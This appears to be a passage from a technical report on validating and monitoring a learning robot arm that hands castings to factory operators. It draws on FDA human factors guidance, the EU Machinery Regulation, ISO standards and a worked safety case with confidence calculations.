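Since the team cannot count rare injuries, it has to look for the mistakes that could lead to them. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives some of the most detailed public advice on how to do this. The FDA regulates medical devices, so its guidance applies to a surgical robot but not to a casting arm, although the casting team can borrow it. The FDA finalised the guidance in 2016 and revised it in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy,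 the revision updated definitions and paperwork but left the process largely unchanged.

The 2016 text distinguishes early tests, which help designers improve a device, from a final validation test of the finished design. In the final test, participants carry out every critical task, meaning any task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly, including tasks that seldom arise. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Operators and maintenance technicians do different work at the casting station, so the team would need at least 30 people. Fifteen people per group is enough to reveal common problems, but even if all 15 operators succeed, up to 18 per cent of operators might still fail, by the same calculation as for the clean handovers.

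The FDA also wants participants to receive realistic training and then wait between an hour and several days before the test, because people forget. If participants make serious errors, the manufacturer has to show with new data that its remedy works, even if the remedy is just better instructions or more training.

Participants must represent the real users, and the manufacturer's own employees generally may not take part. Robotics researchers often test students instead, as Bhat and Shi did in both of their search experiments. Students can reasonably stand in for workers in tests of whether people can see where the arm is heading, but they are a poor substitute when experience, age or the pressure of the job matters. A student might drop more castings than an operator because she has never handled one, but she would probably not lean in to save two minutes, so the results could be wrong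 in either direction.

Questionnaires cannot replace observation. The FDA warns that a user may make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. More often, a user makes no errors but can point out something confusing that might have caused one. The tester should therefore watch first and ask neutral questions afterwards. The tester should also record close calls, in which someone makes a potentially harmful error but recovers in time. If an operator nearly drops a casting but catches it against her hip, the handover would still count as a success, so the success rate would not reflect the problem.

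Close calls happen much more often than injuries, so ten hours of testing may be enough to show where they happen. The team cannot convert a count of close calls into an injury rate, though, because nobody knows how many close calls at this station correspond to one injury.

### Effects that take months

A validation test lasts hours, but an operator may work beside the arm for years. Speakers at the National Academies workshop described changes that a short test would miss. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre where staff became more stressed and anxious after automation took over the easy calls that had given them breaks. David Bates of Harvard expected people to supervise AI less closely as it became more accurate. These were the speakers' examples and opinions, not findings of the National Academies, but Bates's concern is consistent with the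 experiments on automation and failure.

What happened at the call centre could also happen at the casting station. If the arm learns to load the simple castings itself and leaves the operator only the awkward ones, her day may get harder even though each handover stays within the lifting limit. After a week, a month, three months and six months, the team could measure close calls, workload, aches, and how quickly operators respond to a staged fault. It should also follow up anyone who asks to leave the station, because otherwise the later results will come only from people who are happy working with the arm.

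### When retraining voids a test

If the team retrains the arm after 600 clean handovers, those handovers are evidence about a policy that is no longer in use. For robots that keep learning on the job, Eder and colleagues discussed just-in-time certification, in which engineers turn the safety requirements into a monitor that checks the robot's behaviour as it happens. The monitor has to check only what the robot is doing now, instead of everything it might do. The run-time filter on the casting arm works this way for speed and distance, but it cannot detect whether a new rhythm confuses people.

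The FDA has a procedure for deciding when a changed device needs a new test with users, which Fiala and Maiorana (2026) explain in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*. The manufacturer first considers whether the change affects the user interface, the users, the device's uses or setting, the training or the labelling. If it does, the manufacturer considers whether the change affects any critical task, then how complex the interface is, whether the interface has a history of errors and whether existing protections are still adequate.

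In one example, a company improves the algorithm that detects lesions in the gut, but nothing changes for the user, so it needs no new human factors test. In another, the device that programs an implanted drug pump gets a touchscreen with new icons, so the company has to run a new test.

The lesion example could mislead a robot team. Retraining the casting arm changes only software, but the operator deals with that software through the arm's movements. If the arm arrives two seconds earlier, her interface has changed, just as it would if someone moved a button. According to Research Collective, the revised FDA guidance includes "device logic" in its examples of a user interface, which supports this reading. So when the casting team compares the old and new policies after retraining, it should retest any critical task that shows a noticeable difference, while the other results can stand.

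### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the EU. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The date was 14 January in the original text, and IBF Solutions lists the corrected dates in a table.

The Regulation makes ergonomics a legal requirement. Manufacturers must eliminate discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress or reduce them to the minimum possible. They must allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, and avoid monitoring that needs long concentration. A machine that changes its own behaviour must, where relevant, communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. Manufacturers must also consider the principle of "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". The casting arm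 delivers a casting every minute whether or not the operator is ready, which is hard to reconcile with that principle. Letting her call for the next casting with a pedal would fit it better.

The rules for control systems also say that no piece a machine holds may fall or be thrown out, so a dropped casting is a legal matter as well as a lost point. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

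An outside body must assess any machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function. The casting team can probably avoid this assessment by keeping the learned policy separate from a conventional filter and scanner. The team should get legal advice if it trains its own network to detect people, even if that network stops learning before delivery.

Under European Union rules, a later modification to a machine is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a modification must reassess the machine. A factory that retrains its arm to carry much heavier castings could therefore take on duties that were previously the supplier's.

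In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Machinery Regulation. Some machines would otherwise have come under both that Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, but the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the wording). Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

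In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record to show the driver why. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) replies in effect that the existing safety requirements still apply in full, though it accepts that much depends on what the Commission writes.

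Both have a point. The Machinery Regulation already requires self-evolving machines to record data on safety decisions, and manufacturers to keep that data for a year. But the data is recorded only for national authorities that make a reasoned request, so the requirement would not by itself help the driver or a safety representative.

The amendment may affect few robots at first. The UK government expects only a small number of machines to count as high-risk, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). AI that only improves performance or convenience does not count as high-risk. For most learning robots, the ergonomic requirements will therefore matter more than the new AI rules.

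Those requirements do not specify how much stress is "the minimum possible". European standards bodies are supposed to help. CEN-CENELEC's *Signed, sealed, delivered* reports that the official request for new standards covers psychological stress, cognitive workload and safety functions that use machine learning. Meanwhile, the casting team could record workload under several workable designs and, if it does not choose the one with the lowest score, explain why.

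### Standards and the National Academies' findings

ISO 9241, an international standard on how people interact with systems, describes how to design and evaluate a system but doesn't set a passing score. Part 210 describes human-centred design as a cycle in which the team works out who will use the system and where, specifies what they need, produces a design, evaluates it against those needs, and repeats these steps as necessary. Part 11 defines usability in terms of particular users, goals and settings, so a team that tests its robot with students in a laboratory has to argue that the results carry over to operators at the fixture.

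ISO 10218 gives the numbers for distance and force, but no standard yet covers everything about a robot that learns. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) concludes that safety-critical systems in general need new standards, regulations and test methods for machine learning, and that existing government guidance alone cannot meet their strict requirements. It also calls for general AI standards to agree with those of each industry. The EU's amendment is one attempt to do this, by moving the AI requirements for machines into machinery law.

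The committee wanted manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving others to investigate after accidents. It also proposed wider use of independent review boards like those that approve research on people. The first proposal is sensible, but clean test runs alone cannot prove that a system is safe enough, as the 85 years at the casting station show.

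### A safety argument for the handover robot

Engineers deal with this by writing a safety argument, often called a safety case. It states what they claim, for which people and conditions, and which evidence supports each claim. The casting team's main claim might be that policy version 12 is acceptably safe for trained, standing operators who take 4 kg castings with both hands, at up to 60 an hour. It then needs narrower claims that somebody can check:

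| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The arm will not strike an operator with harmful force | Measured stopping distances and contact forces; jams staged with a dummy | A new gripper, a heavier casting or a moved camera |
| The gripper opens only when the operator has the weight | Load sensor tests; handovers by 15 operators, new and experienced | Worn pads or oily castings |
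| The arm cannot move while a technician is inside | Gate opened at every stage of the cycle | Any change to the gate or its wiring |
| The work does not overload the operator | Lifting calculation, muscle recordings and reports of aches | A faster pace, seated work or a different mix of castings |
| Operators can make the station safe after a fault | Timed rehearsals with different faults | Slower times or new staff |

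This kind of argument can combine evidence about separate protections. Suppose that during the 600 test handovers, the policy never commanded a movement that the filter had to block. At 95 per cent confidence, it commands one at most once in 200 handovers. To test the filter, a rig could swing a dummy into the arm's path 30,000 times, which would take about 83 hours at one swing every ten seconds. If the filter responded correctly every time, then at the same confidence it fails at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

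A harmful contact would need both failures. Multiplying the two figures gives at most one in 2 million handovers, or one in about 33,000 hours. The team's target was one in 50,000 hours, so it is not there yet, but another 300 clean handovers would close the gap. (Because the result combines two 95 per cent limits, the team can be only about 90 per cent confident in it.)

The team has replaced 85 years of testing with about 100 hours, but only by assuming that the two failures are independent. If the policy and the filter use the same camera, both will miss an operator who bends down behind the fixture, so the figures can't be multiplied. The calculation also covers only the situations tested. A reviewer from outside the team should look for such flaws, and the human factors specialist should check whether people at the station behave as the argument assumes.

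### What to monitor after deployment

Monitoring should test the assumptions in the safety argument. The arm can log every filter intervention, dropped casting and emergency stop, and every time an operator has to pull twice before the gripper opens. The specialist can add close calls, aches and the times from rehearsals. Each log entry needs to include the policy version, or nobody can tell whether retraining caused a change.

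The team should decide in advance how large a change will require action. Suppose operators had to pull twice an average of four times a shift during the supervised trial. If nothing has changed and these events occur at random, the chance of ten or more in one shift is less than 1 per cent. With ten as the threshold, the team would investigate a false alarm about once every 120 shifts, which is a reasonable amount of extra work for finding worn pads early. A harmful contact or a dropped casting should stop the arm at once, and the team should keep the policy and logs unchanged.

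A robot that is safe in one place may not be safe in another. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the National Academies workshop that Cruise had expanded to San Francisco without training its self-driving cars enough on articulated buses. If the casting arm moves to a second factory where people work in thick gloves, the team should review the claim about the gripper and repeat the tests that support it.

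Much of the monitoring depends on what operators are willing to report. Banks warned the same workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents. The supervisor should therefore not offer a bonus for a month without incidents or use the arm's logs to rank operators. If reports of close calls drop to zero while the log shows as many double pulls as before, operators have probably stopped reporting.
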